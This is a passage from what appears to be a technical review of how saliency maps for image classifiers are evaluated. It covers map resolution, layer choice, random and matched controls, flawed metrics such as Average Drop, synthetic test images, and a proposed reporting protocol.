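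Gradient methods scored almost perfectly on DiFull at every layer because the gradient of a disconnected region is zero. Occlusion also did well, since hiding a disconnected region doesn't change the output. RISE did badly because its random masks often reveal relevant and irrelevant regions together, so it assigns attribution to both.

Grad-CAM's failure on DiFull matters more for networks like VGG19, whose fully connected layers can treat the same feature differently in different places, than for an ordinary ResNet, where averaging the gradient at the last layer loses nothing. DiFull creates a difference between positions that the original ResNet didn't have. Passing DiFull proves little about a map's quality, because the test doesn't check where the saliency falls within the connected photograph.

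### Localisation from the pixels to the last layer

Rao and colleagues first applied the methods to the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of VGG11 and ResNet-18. They later extended the experiments to seven convolutional networks and to layers throughout each one.

At the input, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient did poorly in the grid pointing game. Their positive values were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. Both methods improved steadily at deeper layers and roughly matched Grad-CAM at the final layer.

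Grad-CAM did poorly everywhere except near the last layer. At the input of VGG19 it highlighted edges all over the grid, and its median score was below the 0.25 that a uniform map would get. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight. A feature map that detects edges responds in all four photographs, and changing its weight can't shift that response towards one of them.

Five of the seven networks average their final feature maps, so Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient and Grad-CAM must agree algebraically at the last layer. Only the results on the two VGG networks can therefore test Rao and colleagues' view that much of the usual gap between the methods comes from applying them at different layers. Those results support it. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient also localised well on both VGG networks, and on VGG19 their scores for individual grids correlated strongly with Grad-CAM's.

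LRP was an exception and localised well at every layer. But the version tested passes back only positive contributions through the convolutional layers, so the pattern of positive and negative values at the last layer is largely preserved at the pixels. With little or no extra weight on positive contributions, LRP localised poorly at the input. A method that traces the score through the whole network can therefore still get most of its localisation from the last few layers.

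LRP can also be badly wrong about which regions matter. Rao and colleagues inserted a layer into a DiFull network without changing any of its outputs. LRP then gave most of the relevance to the photographs that could not have influenced the class score.

### Smoothing a map of the whole network

If full-network maps localise badly because they are noisy, blurring them should help. Rao and colleagues blurred the finished maps of Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient using Gaussian kernels $K$ pixels wide with a standard deviation of $K/4$. FORGrad instead filters the gradient before the method uses it.

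On VGG19, localisation improved as the kernel grew. With a 257-pixel kernel, Integrated Gradients at the input localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though Integrated Gradients explained the entire network. Explaining more layers therefore doesn't necessarily make localisation worse.

Part of the improvement comes from the score ignoring negative values. Suppose the right photograph contains two pixels, 5 and −4, and another photograph contains 4 and −5. The positive values give a score of 5/(5 + 4), or 0.56. Averaging the pixels within each photograph gives 0.5 for the right one and −0.5 for the other, which raises the score to 1.

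This cancellation has some justification. VGG19 is built from linear pieces, so the Input×Gradient values of all pixels add up to the class score, apart from constant terms called biases. A local sum therefore estimates how much a region contributed, while the positive values alone exaggerate it. But the largest kernel spreads a single pixel into a blob about 150 pixels wide at half its peak, while a Grad-CAM cell on VGG19 is 16 pixels wide. Smoothing removed nearly all of the map's fine detail, and the test on which the smoothed map scored best only checks whether the attribution falls in the correct quarter of the picture.

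Smoothing also made the methods succeed and fail on the same pictures as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's localisation scores at the input and Grad-CAM's at the last layer.

| Method and network | No smoothing | 33 pixels | 65 pixels | 129 pixels | 257 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet-152 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
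| Input×Gradient, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Input×Gradient, ResNet-152 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Smoothing Input×Gradient improved its results only slightly on the ResNets. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales the values inside a network so that they centre on zero. The shift can turn a positive value negative, so the sign of the value multiplied by its gradient no longer shows reliably whether a feature counts for or against the class. Some of that information moves into the biases, which Input×Gradient leaves out. They tested this by repeating the experiment on a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation, and larger smoothing kernels no longer improved the results systematically.

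Integrated Gradients still benefited from smoothing on ResNet-18, perhaps because it doesn't lose the effect of the biases in the same way.

Blurred maps also localised better than SmoothGrad maps on VGG11 and ResNet-18, except for Input×Gradient on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues ran SmoothGrad on 15 noisy copies of each image at its best noise level, whereas blurring needed no extra runs of the network.

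### Finer class activation maps

Other researchers have tried to add detail to CAMs instead of removing it from full-resolution maps. Using an earlier layer adds detail but usually makes the maps much less accurate. *Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) measured how well maps separate an object's pixels from the background. Even a method designed for intermediate layers scored 30.97% lower at an early ResNet layer with 56×56 cells than at the last layer.

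Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *LayerCAM*, replaced Grad-CAM's single weight per feature map with a separate weight for every cell. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022), which applies the method to voices, gives the formula as

$$L^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right) A^k_{ij}\right).$$

With LayerCAM, an edge detector can contribute to the map in one part of the image and not in another. Unlike HiResCAM, LayerCAM ignores negative gradients. If two feature maps contribute 5 and −5 at the same cell, HiResCAM gives the cell 0 and LayerCAM gives it 5. Jiang and colleagues compute maps at several layers and merge them, so the deep layers supply the rough position and the early layers supply the detail.

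LayerCAM passed DiFull, as expected from its separate weights, but its maps at the input were weak and noisy in the grid pointing game. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) attributes such noise to shattered gradients, which vary erratically in deep networks, and takes its weights from LRP instead of from gradients.

In Englebert and colleagues' tests on 2,000 ImageNet images, LayerCAM had a better deletion score than Grad-CAM on both VGG16 (0.14 against 0.18) and ResNet-50 (0.30 against 0.31). The two methods had the same insertion scores, 0.58 on VGG16 and 0.65 on ResNet-50. The finer map therefore helped mainly on the deletion score, which tends to favour fine maps.

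#### Enlarging the image

*CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) still uses the last layer but enlarges the image instead. An enlarged copy about 1,000 pixels wide produces roughly 32×32 cells at that layer, rather than 7×7.

CAMERAS runs the network on copies of the image at several sizes, from the original up to about 1,000 pixels, and skips any copy that changes the predicted class. It resizes the feature maps and gradients from each copy to the original image size and averages them. It then multiplies the averaged feature maps by the averaged gradients, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products across feature maps.

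Jalwana and colleagues tested the method on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO. They used the original pointing game, which only checks whether a map's highest value falls on the object. The table gives the percentage of hits.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
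| Plain gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| CAMERAS | 86.2 | 94.2 | 55.4 | 69.9 |

CAMERAS scored 12.6 percentage points higher than Grad-CAM on COCO with ResNet-50, but it was barely ahead on COCO with VGG16 and slightly behind on VOC. Methods are also hard to tell apart on VOC, because always choosing the centre of the image scores almost 70%.

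Jalwana and colleagues attribute the method's success partly to its use of separate gradients for separate positions. But if the ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps in the usual way, the gradient is the same at every position, so the large gain must have come from the enlarged copies. CAMERAS and Grad-CAM also explain the same layers, so this comparison comes closer than most to changing the resolution at a fixed depth.

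However, enlarging an image changes more than the sharpness of the network's response. A filter that covered a whole eye in the original may cover only part of it in the copy. The check on the predicted class removes copies that change the prediction, but it keeps those for which the network reaches the same prediction from different features.

The pointing game doesn't measure the detail in the rest of the map. To assess this detail, Jalwana and colleagues multiplied the image by its saliency map and divided the resulting class probability by the map's average value. A map that preserves a probability of 0.8 with an average saliency of 0.25 scores 3.2. On ResNet, CAMERAS scored 3.20 and Grad-CAM 2.33. Compact maps that preserve the prediction score higher, so the measure resembles a single step of an insertion test with soft edges.

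#### Multiplying maps from several layers

Poly-CAM (Englebert and colleagues' method for refining a last-layer CAM) and RefineCAM both multiply maps from several layers, but they use the layers differently. Poly-CAM normalises each finer map within every coarse cell, so an earlier layer can redistribute importance within a cell but not between cells, except through interpolation. Englebert and colleagues found this normalisation critical to the method.

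The best version, PCAM±, weights each feature map by how much the classifier's probability rises when only the area marked by the map is shown, plus how much it falls when that area is missing. On VGG16, PCAM± scored 0.61 on insertion and 0.15 on deletion, against 0.58 and 0.18 for Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, it scored 0.67 and 0.28, against 0.65 and 0.31. The gains are modest but appear on both scores, so they don't seem to come from the usual trade-off, in which deletion improves and insertion worsens.

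RefineCAM, which Domeniconi and colleagues introduced in 2026, works with any CAM method and leaves out the normalisation. For a chosen layer $l$, it takes the CAM from that layer and from every deeper layer on a list, enlarges each to the image's size by bilinear interpolation, and multiplies them:

$$R^c_l = \prod_{l' \ge l} \text{up}\left(L^c_{l'}\right).$$

RefineCAM then rescales the product of the maps to run from 0 to 1. Suppose two pixels both have the value 0.9 in the shallowest map. The first has 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 in three deeper maps, and the second has 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their products are 0.45 and 0.002, so the deeper maps reduce the second pixel almost to zero. Domeniconi and colleagues compare the multiplication to a logical AND, because a pixel has to matter at every layer to keep a high value. But a zero at any layer makes the product zero, so RefineCAM can't recover evidence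 that one of the maps missed.

Without normalisation, a shallow map can also reverse the order in which a deeper map ranks two regions. Suppose two coarse cells have the values 0.8 and 0.4 at the last layer, and their averages in a shallower map are 0.1 and 0.9. Ignoring interpolation, RefineCAM gives them averages of 0.08 and 0.36, so the second cell now ranks higher. Poly-CAM would leave the averages at 0.8 and 0.4.

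Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM on 1,000 ImageNet images. They scored the maps with ARCC, their composite metric, which combines ROAD with measures of how compact and stable a map is. Each entry below gives the score of the CAM at the shallowest layer, then the score after refinement. Higher scores are better.

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
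| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.37 / 0.51 | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.47 / 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.30 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.64 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 / 0.29 | 0.37 / 0.54 | 0.41 / 0.50 | 0.34 / 0.35 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.28 / 0.09 | 0.42 / 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 / 0.37 | 0.51 / 0.44 | 0.28 / 0.19 | 0.39 / 0.36 |

Refinement improved the scores of four of the five methods on all three convolutional networks, but it lowered the score of Guided Grad-CAM on every network. On Swin-Tiny, a transformer, it lowered the score of every method except Score-CAM. On VGG11, DeepLift scored 0.54 without refinement, higher than every CAM in the table.

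The choice of baseline also favors RefineCAM. Domeniconi and colleagues compared the refined maps with the noisy shallow-layer CAMs that the method starts from, so the table doesn't show whether RefineCAM improves on the usual last-layer CAMs.

Some of the gain may come from compactness alone, since multiplying values between 0 and 1 tends to leave only a few high ones. A second experiment, on 100 images, shows how large this effect can be. Grad-CAM++ had an average ARCC of 0.63 with the product of the maps and 0.57 with their geometric mean. The geometric mean is a root of the product, so both versions rank the pixels in the same order. ROAD depends only on that order, so the 0.06 difference must come from the other two parts of the metric. Deletion and insertion also depend only on the order, so they would give both versions the same scores.

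#### Detail for a different purpose

Many of the finer CAMs come from work on locating objects without hand-drawn outlines, where a good map covers the whole object. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) criticises LayerCAM's highlighted areas as discontinuous. Its method adds up positive gradients from several layers and averages them within superpixels, which it finds by clustering the network's feature maps. With this method, the network classified and located the object correctly in 51.7% of ImageNet images, 4.5 percentage points more than with LayerCAM.

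This makes the map better for drawing boxes, but not necessarily more faithful. If a classifier recognises a dog by its face, a faithful map should leave out most of the body, even though a map for locating dogs should include it.

### The layer that users see

One objection to equal-layer tests is that they compare algorithms, while users compare the maps their software produces. By default, *TorchCAM*, a software library for computing CAMs, uses the last convolutional layer that still has a spatial grid. Knowing that Grad-CAM fails at the input does little to help someone choose between this default and ordinary Integrated Gradients, because hardly anyone applies Grad-CAM there.

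The objection is fair if the question is which default map to use, but a test of the defaults can't show why one did better. If Grad-CAM scores higher, a user might conclude that averaged gradients are a better way to find evidence, when applying Integrated Gradients at the last layer would have produced much the same map. For someone who only needs a coarse location, the choice of layer matters more than the choice between these methods, and Rao and colleagues suggest Integrated Gradients at the last layer as an alternative to Grad-CAM.

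Equal-layer tests also require choosing a layer, and the choice can determine the result. Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient are nearly the same method at the end of a ResNet, but Grad-CAM is at a severe disadvantage in the early layers. Methods such as the full form of LayerCAM, Poly-CAM and RefineCAM merge several layers, so there is no single depth at which to compare them. Reporting results for a range of layers, as Rao and colleagues do, is safer than picking one.

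The effect of equal depth on deletion and insertion scores is less clear, because Rao and colleagues measured only localisation. At the last layer of a ResNet, Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient would score almost the same, since their maps differ only where Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. At other shared layers, different methods could do best on deletion and insertion. When Herdt and colleagues applied gradient methods at different layers of ordinary ResNets, the best layer for deletion had a finer resolution than the best layer for insertion.

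## Controls and test images with known answers

Using equal tiles and equal layers makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't show what an uninformative map would have scored. Deletion and insertion scores have no fixed chance level. Muzellec and colleagues' random maps had deletion scores, where lower is better, of 0.205 when smooth and 0.138 when scattered. By that standard, a score of 0.17 would be better than chance for a smooth map and worse than chance for a scattered one.

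Researchers can check for this by putting an uninformative map, called a control, through the same test as the real one. They can also build images in which they know where the evidence is, and compare each map with that location.

### Scoring a map against its own control

Random controls are already common. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports one for a hand-sign classifier, averaged over 200 images. Grad-CAM's insertion score was 0.888, which is less impressive given that restoring pixels in random order scored 0.605. On deletion, Grad-CAM scored 0.081 and the random order 0.211. But the control removes scattered pixels and Grad-CAM removes solid regions, so these gaps combine the effects of choosing the right pixels and of how those pixels are arranged.

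A matched control has the same grid and smoothness as the map it is compared with. A normalised score then shows how far the method gets from its control towards a good reference map:

$$N = \frac{s_{\text{method}} - s_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{reference}} - s_{\text{random}}}.$$

A method that matches its control scores 0, and one that matches the reference scores 1. The formula also works for deletion, because a good map makes both differences negative and their ratio stays positive. The reference can be the best ranking that a search finds on the same grid.

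The deletion scores below are invented, and lower raw scores are better.

| | Fine map, 224×224 | Coarse map, 7×7 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Matched random control | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Reference | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Normalised score (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The fine map has the better raw score, but mostly because removing scattered pixels lowers the probability even when they are chosen using a random map. The coarse map's score is halfway between those of its control and its reference, so it ranks higher than the fine map after normalisation.

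A weak reference can distort the normalised score. If the search on the fine grid had stopped at 0.11, the fine map's normalised score would have been 0.67. Because the grids are nested, a good ranking of coarse cells is also a good ranking of pixels, so the fine map's reference should be at least about as good as the coarse map's. That would limit the fine map's normalised score to 0.40. The ratio is also unstable when the reference and the control have similar scores, so averaging the raw scores over all images before dividing is safer.

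### What a shared control can't correct

If both maps in the table had been compared with the scattered control, the coarse map's 0.15 would have counted as worse than random. Nielsen and colleagues got a similar result on 5,000 small photographs. They divided each method's accuracy curve by the curve for a map of random pixel noise, so the control always equalled one. On an ordinary ResNet-18, Grad-CAM did worse than the noise on deletion but was the only method to beat it on insertion.

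They applied Grad-CAM at the first convolutional layer, so we can infer little from this about the usual last-layer maps. Even at that layer, Grad-CAM's maps were probably smoother than pixel noise, so the removed pixels were probably arranged differently, which could have contributed to both results.

Dividing by a common control makes classifiers with different accuracies easier to compare. It can't correct a comparison between methods on the same classifier, because it divides all their curves by the same number at each step, which leaves the order of the methods at that step unchanged. Only controls that differ between methods can correct for differences in resolution.

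Nielsen and colleagues' own metric, EvalAttAI, avoids removing pixels. It repeatedly adds a small multiple of the map $a$ to the image,

$$x_{s+1} = x_s + 0.1\,a,$$

and measures how quickly accuracy falls. Only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently beat random noise, and Grad-CAM came last on all three networks tested with these photographs. The gradient's success is partly built into the test, since for a small change of a given size, the gradient is the direction in which a network's output changes fastest. Adding a smooth map mostly brightens or darkens whole areas, which classifiers often tolerate. EvalAttAI therefore avoids the artificial edges of deletion but probably still favours some kinds of map for their texture.

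### Making a matched control

Random noise on a 7×7 grid, enlarged in the same way as a CAM, has the same grid as the CAM but may not be as smooth. Neighbouring cells of a real CAM tend to have similar values, so its top ten cells usually form one or two blobs, whereas the noise's top ten cells are scattered over the image.

Shu used four kinds of control to test whether patterns shared by reconstructed images were stronger than chance. Applied to saliency maps, they would preserve different properties:

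- **Shuffled positions** keep the map's values but destroy its smoothness.
- **Randomised phases** keep the strength of each spatial frequency, so the control is about as smooth as the map, but its high values are in new places.
- **A map from another image** keeps the method's typical shapes and its preference for certain positions.
- **Matched Gaussian noise** keeps only the chosen statistics, such as the mean and variance.

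A map from another image is an especially useful control for photographs with the object in the middle. Always guessing the centre scored almost 70% in Jalwana and colleagues' pointing game on PASCAL VOC, so a map from another photograph may score well without any information about the current one. The other image should belong to a different class, or the control may contain real evidence about where objects of that class usually appear. Phase randomisation removes the preference for the centre, so comparing the two controls would show how much that preference adds to the score.

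### Comparing a map with its inverse

A single random map is a noisy control. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) proposes comparing each map with its inverse instead, which reverses the regions' order of importance. If four regions have the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the inverse map gives them 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. The Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) is the score of the original map minus the score of the inverse.

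For pixel flipping, QGE is the familiar difference between insertion and deletion, because keeping the top features of the inverse map means removing the top features of the original. The proposal adds a reason for using this difference and a way to apply it to other metrics.

The inverse of a map is also a matched control of a sort, since it has the same grid and its contours follow the same lines. But it is still informative, because the inverse of a good map is a very bad one. QGE measures how much the order matters, and a random ranking scores zero on average.

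Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested the idea on 25 images, sampling 10,000 random rankings for each. They used Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, to measure how well the corrected scores kept the order of the original scores. The table shows the gain in $\tau$ from using QGE instead of subtracting the score of one random map.

| ImageNet network | 32×32-pixel regions | Single pixels |
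|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.110 | 0.018 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.150 | 0.019 |
| VGG16 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.139 | 0.040 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.132 | 0.017 |

These gains are easier to interpret with an estimate of the baseline $\tau$. Suppose two random rankings have scores $q_1$ and $q_2$, their random controls have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, and all four scores come from the same distribution. Subtracting the controls preserves the order unless $r_1 - r_2$ has the same sign as $q_1 - q_2$ and is larger in magnitude. The signs agree in half of all pairs, and the control difference is larger in half of those. The order is therefore preserved in three-quarters of pairs, so $\tau$ is 0.5. With QGE, the figures in the table mean that about 80% to 83% of pairs keep their order for 32×32 regions, but only 76% to 77% do for single pixels.

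For single pixels, the inverse of a random ranking was hardly a better control than another random ranking. Eiras-Franco and colleagues link the larger gain for regions to the higher quality of region-level explanations. In smaller experiments with tabular data, QGE's advantage also grew as the explanations improved, so QGE may help more with real saliency maps than with random ones.

### Uninformative maps that score well

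Uninformative maps can also expose a bad metric. Average Drop multiplies the image by the saliency map, so that only the highlighted parts stay bright, and measures the percentage fall in class probability. If $p$ is the original probability and $o$ is the probability for the masked image, then

$$\text{AD} = \frac{\max(0,\,p-o)}{p}.$$

Average Drop measures how much the model's confidence in a class falls when the image is multiplied by the saliency map, so lower is better. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score of 0%. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues showed this problem in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top-left pixel. On ResNet-50, Fake-CAM's Average Drop over 50,000 images was 0.38%, compared with 8.61% for Score-CAM and 32.99% for Grad-CAM.

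The same bias affects comparisons between real maps. Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM maps had the same grid, but the average value of the Grad-CAM++ maps was about twice as high, at 0.44 against 0.22. Grad-CAM++ also had a much lower Average Drop, at 12.82%. Some of that improvement could come from leaving more of the image visible.

On ResNet-50, Fake-CAM scored worse than Grad-CAM on both deletion (0.381 against 0.175, where lower is better) and insertion (0.387 against 0.485, where higher is better). On VGG16, it again did worse on deletion (0.329 against 0.111) but better on insertion (0.357 against 0.196). Nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels are tied, so the sorting routine decides the order in which insertion restores them, and this uninformative order can evidently beat a real method on insertion alone.

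Cohen and colleagues tested a metric that draws the smallest rectangle around a map's highest-scoring pixels and checks whether the classifier makes the same prediction from that rectangle alone. On most networks, the metric could not clearly separate random maps from real ones, probably in large part because a random map's highest-scoring pixels are scattered across the image. If a random map selects 10% of the pixels in a 224×224 image, the chance that it misses the entire top row is $0.9^{224}$, or less than one in ten billion. The rectangle therefore covers almost the whole image, and the prediction stays the same.

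Poppi and colleagues tried to repair Average Drop by combining it with two other measures. Complexity is in effect the average value of the map, after rescaling to run from 0 to 1. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map, computed for the masked image. Their combined metric, ADCC, is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{AD}}\right)^{-1}.$$

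ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low whenever one of its parts is low. One part is 1 minus complexity. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is almost 0.

Domeniconi and colleagues got around this with HalfCAM, a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Its complexity is 0.5. If the dimmed image keeps its original probability and its map is identical to the first, ADCC is $3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75$, which equals, to two decimals, the average for Grad-CAM in Poppi and colleagues' ResNet-50 test. In experiments on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM got Average Drop and ADCC scores comparable with those of real CAMs.

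### Shapes on unrelated backgrounds

A metric can reject trivial maps and still rank real ones badly. To test for this, Domeniconi and colleagues created images with a known answer by placing filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from *Where's Waldo?* The network had to classify the type of shape. The shapes varied in colour, position, rotation and size, and some were made very small to challenge coarse maps.

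All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background could not help the network choose between them. The test images also used different backgrounds from the training images. The networks were about 99% accurate, so Domeniconi and colleagues assumed that they relied on the shapes, and used each shape's pixels as the correct map. They compared this map, $G$, with a saliency map $L$ by cosine similarity:

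$$\text{similarity} = \frac{L\cdot G}{\lVert L\rVert\,\lVert G\rVert}.$$

They then ran ten saliency methods on four networks and checked which metrics correlated best with the similarity scores. Average Drop, although widely used, had the lowest correlation. ARCC, which is ADCC with Average Drop replaced by ROAD's difference between LeRF and MoRF, had the highest. They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts. Average Drop came last again, but ARCC and ROAD were about equal.

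The networks' accuracy shows that they used the shapes, but not that they used every pixel of a shape equally. A network might recognise a square by its corners. Suppose a square covers 100 pixels and the network uses only 25 of them. A map that marks exactly those 25 has a similarity of $25/\sqrt{25\times100} = 0.50$. A map that marks the whole square and another 100 pixels of background is less faithful to the network, but it has a higher similarity of $100/\sqrt{200\times100} = 0.71$.

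It also limits how high a coarse map can score. If a shape covers 256 pixels inside one 32×32-pixel cell, a map that marks only that cell scores $256/\sqrt{1024\times256} = 0.50$, even though no other single cell would score higher. That score is fair if the user needs the shape's outline. To find out whether a method chose the right cell, one could average the correct map over the same cells before comparing. The CAMs in the experiment came from the shallowest stage of each network, so the results don't show how the usual last-layer maps would have done.

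### Why ARCC rewards compact maps

In full, ARCC is

$$\text{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}.$$

HalfCAM scores badly because it has no useful order as measured by ROAD. ARCC is a harmonic mean, which only makes sense for positive numbers, so it needs a separate rule for maps with a negative ROAD score.

ARCC's complexity term rewards maps with few high values, so the score can change even when the pixel ranking stays the same. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value of a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8, which turns 0.1 into 0.75 and makes the map look much more spread out. Its ROAD score stayed at 0.71, while its ARCC score fell from 0.83 to 0.63. They consider this sensitivity an advantage because it separates broad maps from localised ones.

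It also lets researchers raise the score without finding better evidence. For example, a hypothetical map with a coherency of 0.95, a ROAD score of 0.70 and a complexity of 0.40 has an ARCC of 0.72. If squaring or cubing the map's values lowered its complexity to 0.10 and left coherency unchanged, its ARCC would rise to 0.84. A full-resolution map may already have this advantage, since one extreme pixel can set the top of the scale and leave almost every other pixel near zero.

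ARCC may have done better than ROAD on the shapes partly because it rewards compact maps, and the correct map for a small shape is compact. ARCC had no clear advantage on FunnyBirds. Images with known answers can therefore validate a metric for one kind of evidence without showing that it works for others.

### When overlap and deletion disagree

Hand-drawn outlines on photographs can penalise a correct map, as the pointing game can, although they seem a more realistic source of known answers. Shu compared CAMs with a method that carries the class signal back to the pixels, using photographs of 200 bird species and a ConvNeXt classifier. Score-CAM had the best overlap with the birds' outlines, at 0.576 against 0.319 for Shu's method. But it had a worse deletion score, at 0.426 against 0.164 (lower is better).

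Overlap here is the area that the map and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover. If a classifier recognises a bird by its head, and the head fills a fifth of the bird's outline, a map that marks exactly the head has an overlap of 0.2. Shu gives a similar explanation, that smooth CAMs cover broad regions while the new method emphasises smaller structures.

Some of Shu's lead on deletion could come from finer resolution, and a matched control for each method would help show how much. But the new method also had the best insertion score, at 0.762, which was 0.134 higher than the next best. Resolution alone is unlikely to explain a lead on both scores.

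Whether the extra detail matters depends on the task. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) argues that a coarse map may be enough for distinguishing cats from dogs but not bird species from one another. In the paper's example, a classifier labels one albatross correctly and mistakes another for a frigatebird. Conventional maps highlight the bird in both cases, so they don't show which feature caused the mistake.

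### The printed characters on chest X-rays

A fine map can reveal a classifier's error that people can then confirm. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes applying *iGOS++* to a classifier trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19. Some maps highlighted printed characters in the corner of the image. When the researchers blurred the chest and left only a character visible, the classifier still predicted COVID-19. Removing the characters from the data improved the classifier's precision and recall.

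The blurred image is stronger evidence than any deletion score because it shows directly that the character was sufficient for the prediction. A map that didn't highlight the character therefore left out something important. Grad-CAM highlighted only the general area of the chest.

The retrospective attributes this to Grad-CAM's low resolution. Resolution is probably only part of the explanation, since a 7×7 map has a cell in each corner and could have highlighted the right one. But a finer grid was needed to show that the evidence was the character itself rather than something else in that corner. Running iGOS++ on the same X-rays at 7×7 would show how much of its success depended on resolution.

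Researchers could also create such cases on purpose. Domeniconi and colleagues describe a tumour classifier whose positive training images all contain a small cross, which the network learns to use. Adding such a mark to real images would give a known answer with realistic textures, as long as researchers first confirm that removing it changes the prediction. Varying the mark's size would show the smallest mark that each method can locate.

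### A protocol for reporting comparisons

The following steps would let readers judge whether resolution could explain a difference in scores.

1. **Grid:** Report the number of cells in each map before resizing, and the size of any mask or blur that limits its effective resolution.
2. **Removal unit:** Remove regions of the same size for every method. State how the test combines the values within a region, including whether it keeps their signs.
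3. **Resizing rule:** Name the interpolation method and the rule for breaking ties. If the regions coincide with a map's cells, rank the original values.
4. **Baseline image:** Use the same fill for every method, report the class probability it leaves when it replaces the whole image, and repeat the test with a second fill.
5. **Layer:** State which layer each method explains. Where possible, add a comparison at a shared layer, or at several.
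6. **Matched control:** Score several uninformative maps with the same grid and smoothness as each method's maps. Report the raw scores and the control scores beside any normalised score, and explain how the reference was chosen.
7. **Region sizes:** Repeat the test with at least two sizes, such as 8×8 and 32×32 pixels, and report any changes in the ranking. Give deletion and insertion separately at each size.

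Most of these steps have precedents. Qi and colleagues reported scores by grid, Schulz and colleagues used equal tiles of two sizes, Blücher and colleagues varied both the fill and the number of regions, and Rao and colleagues compared methods at shared layers. Random controls are also established practice. Other parts of the protocol are a synthesis of the evidence on resolution: matching the control to each map's grid and smoothness, normalising with a reference for that grid, the rules for resizing, and the combination of all seven steps. The protocol as a whole still needs an experimental test.
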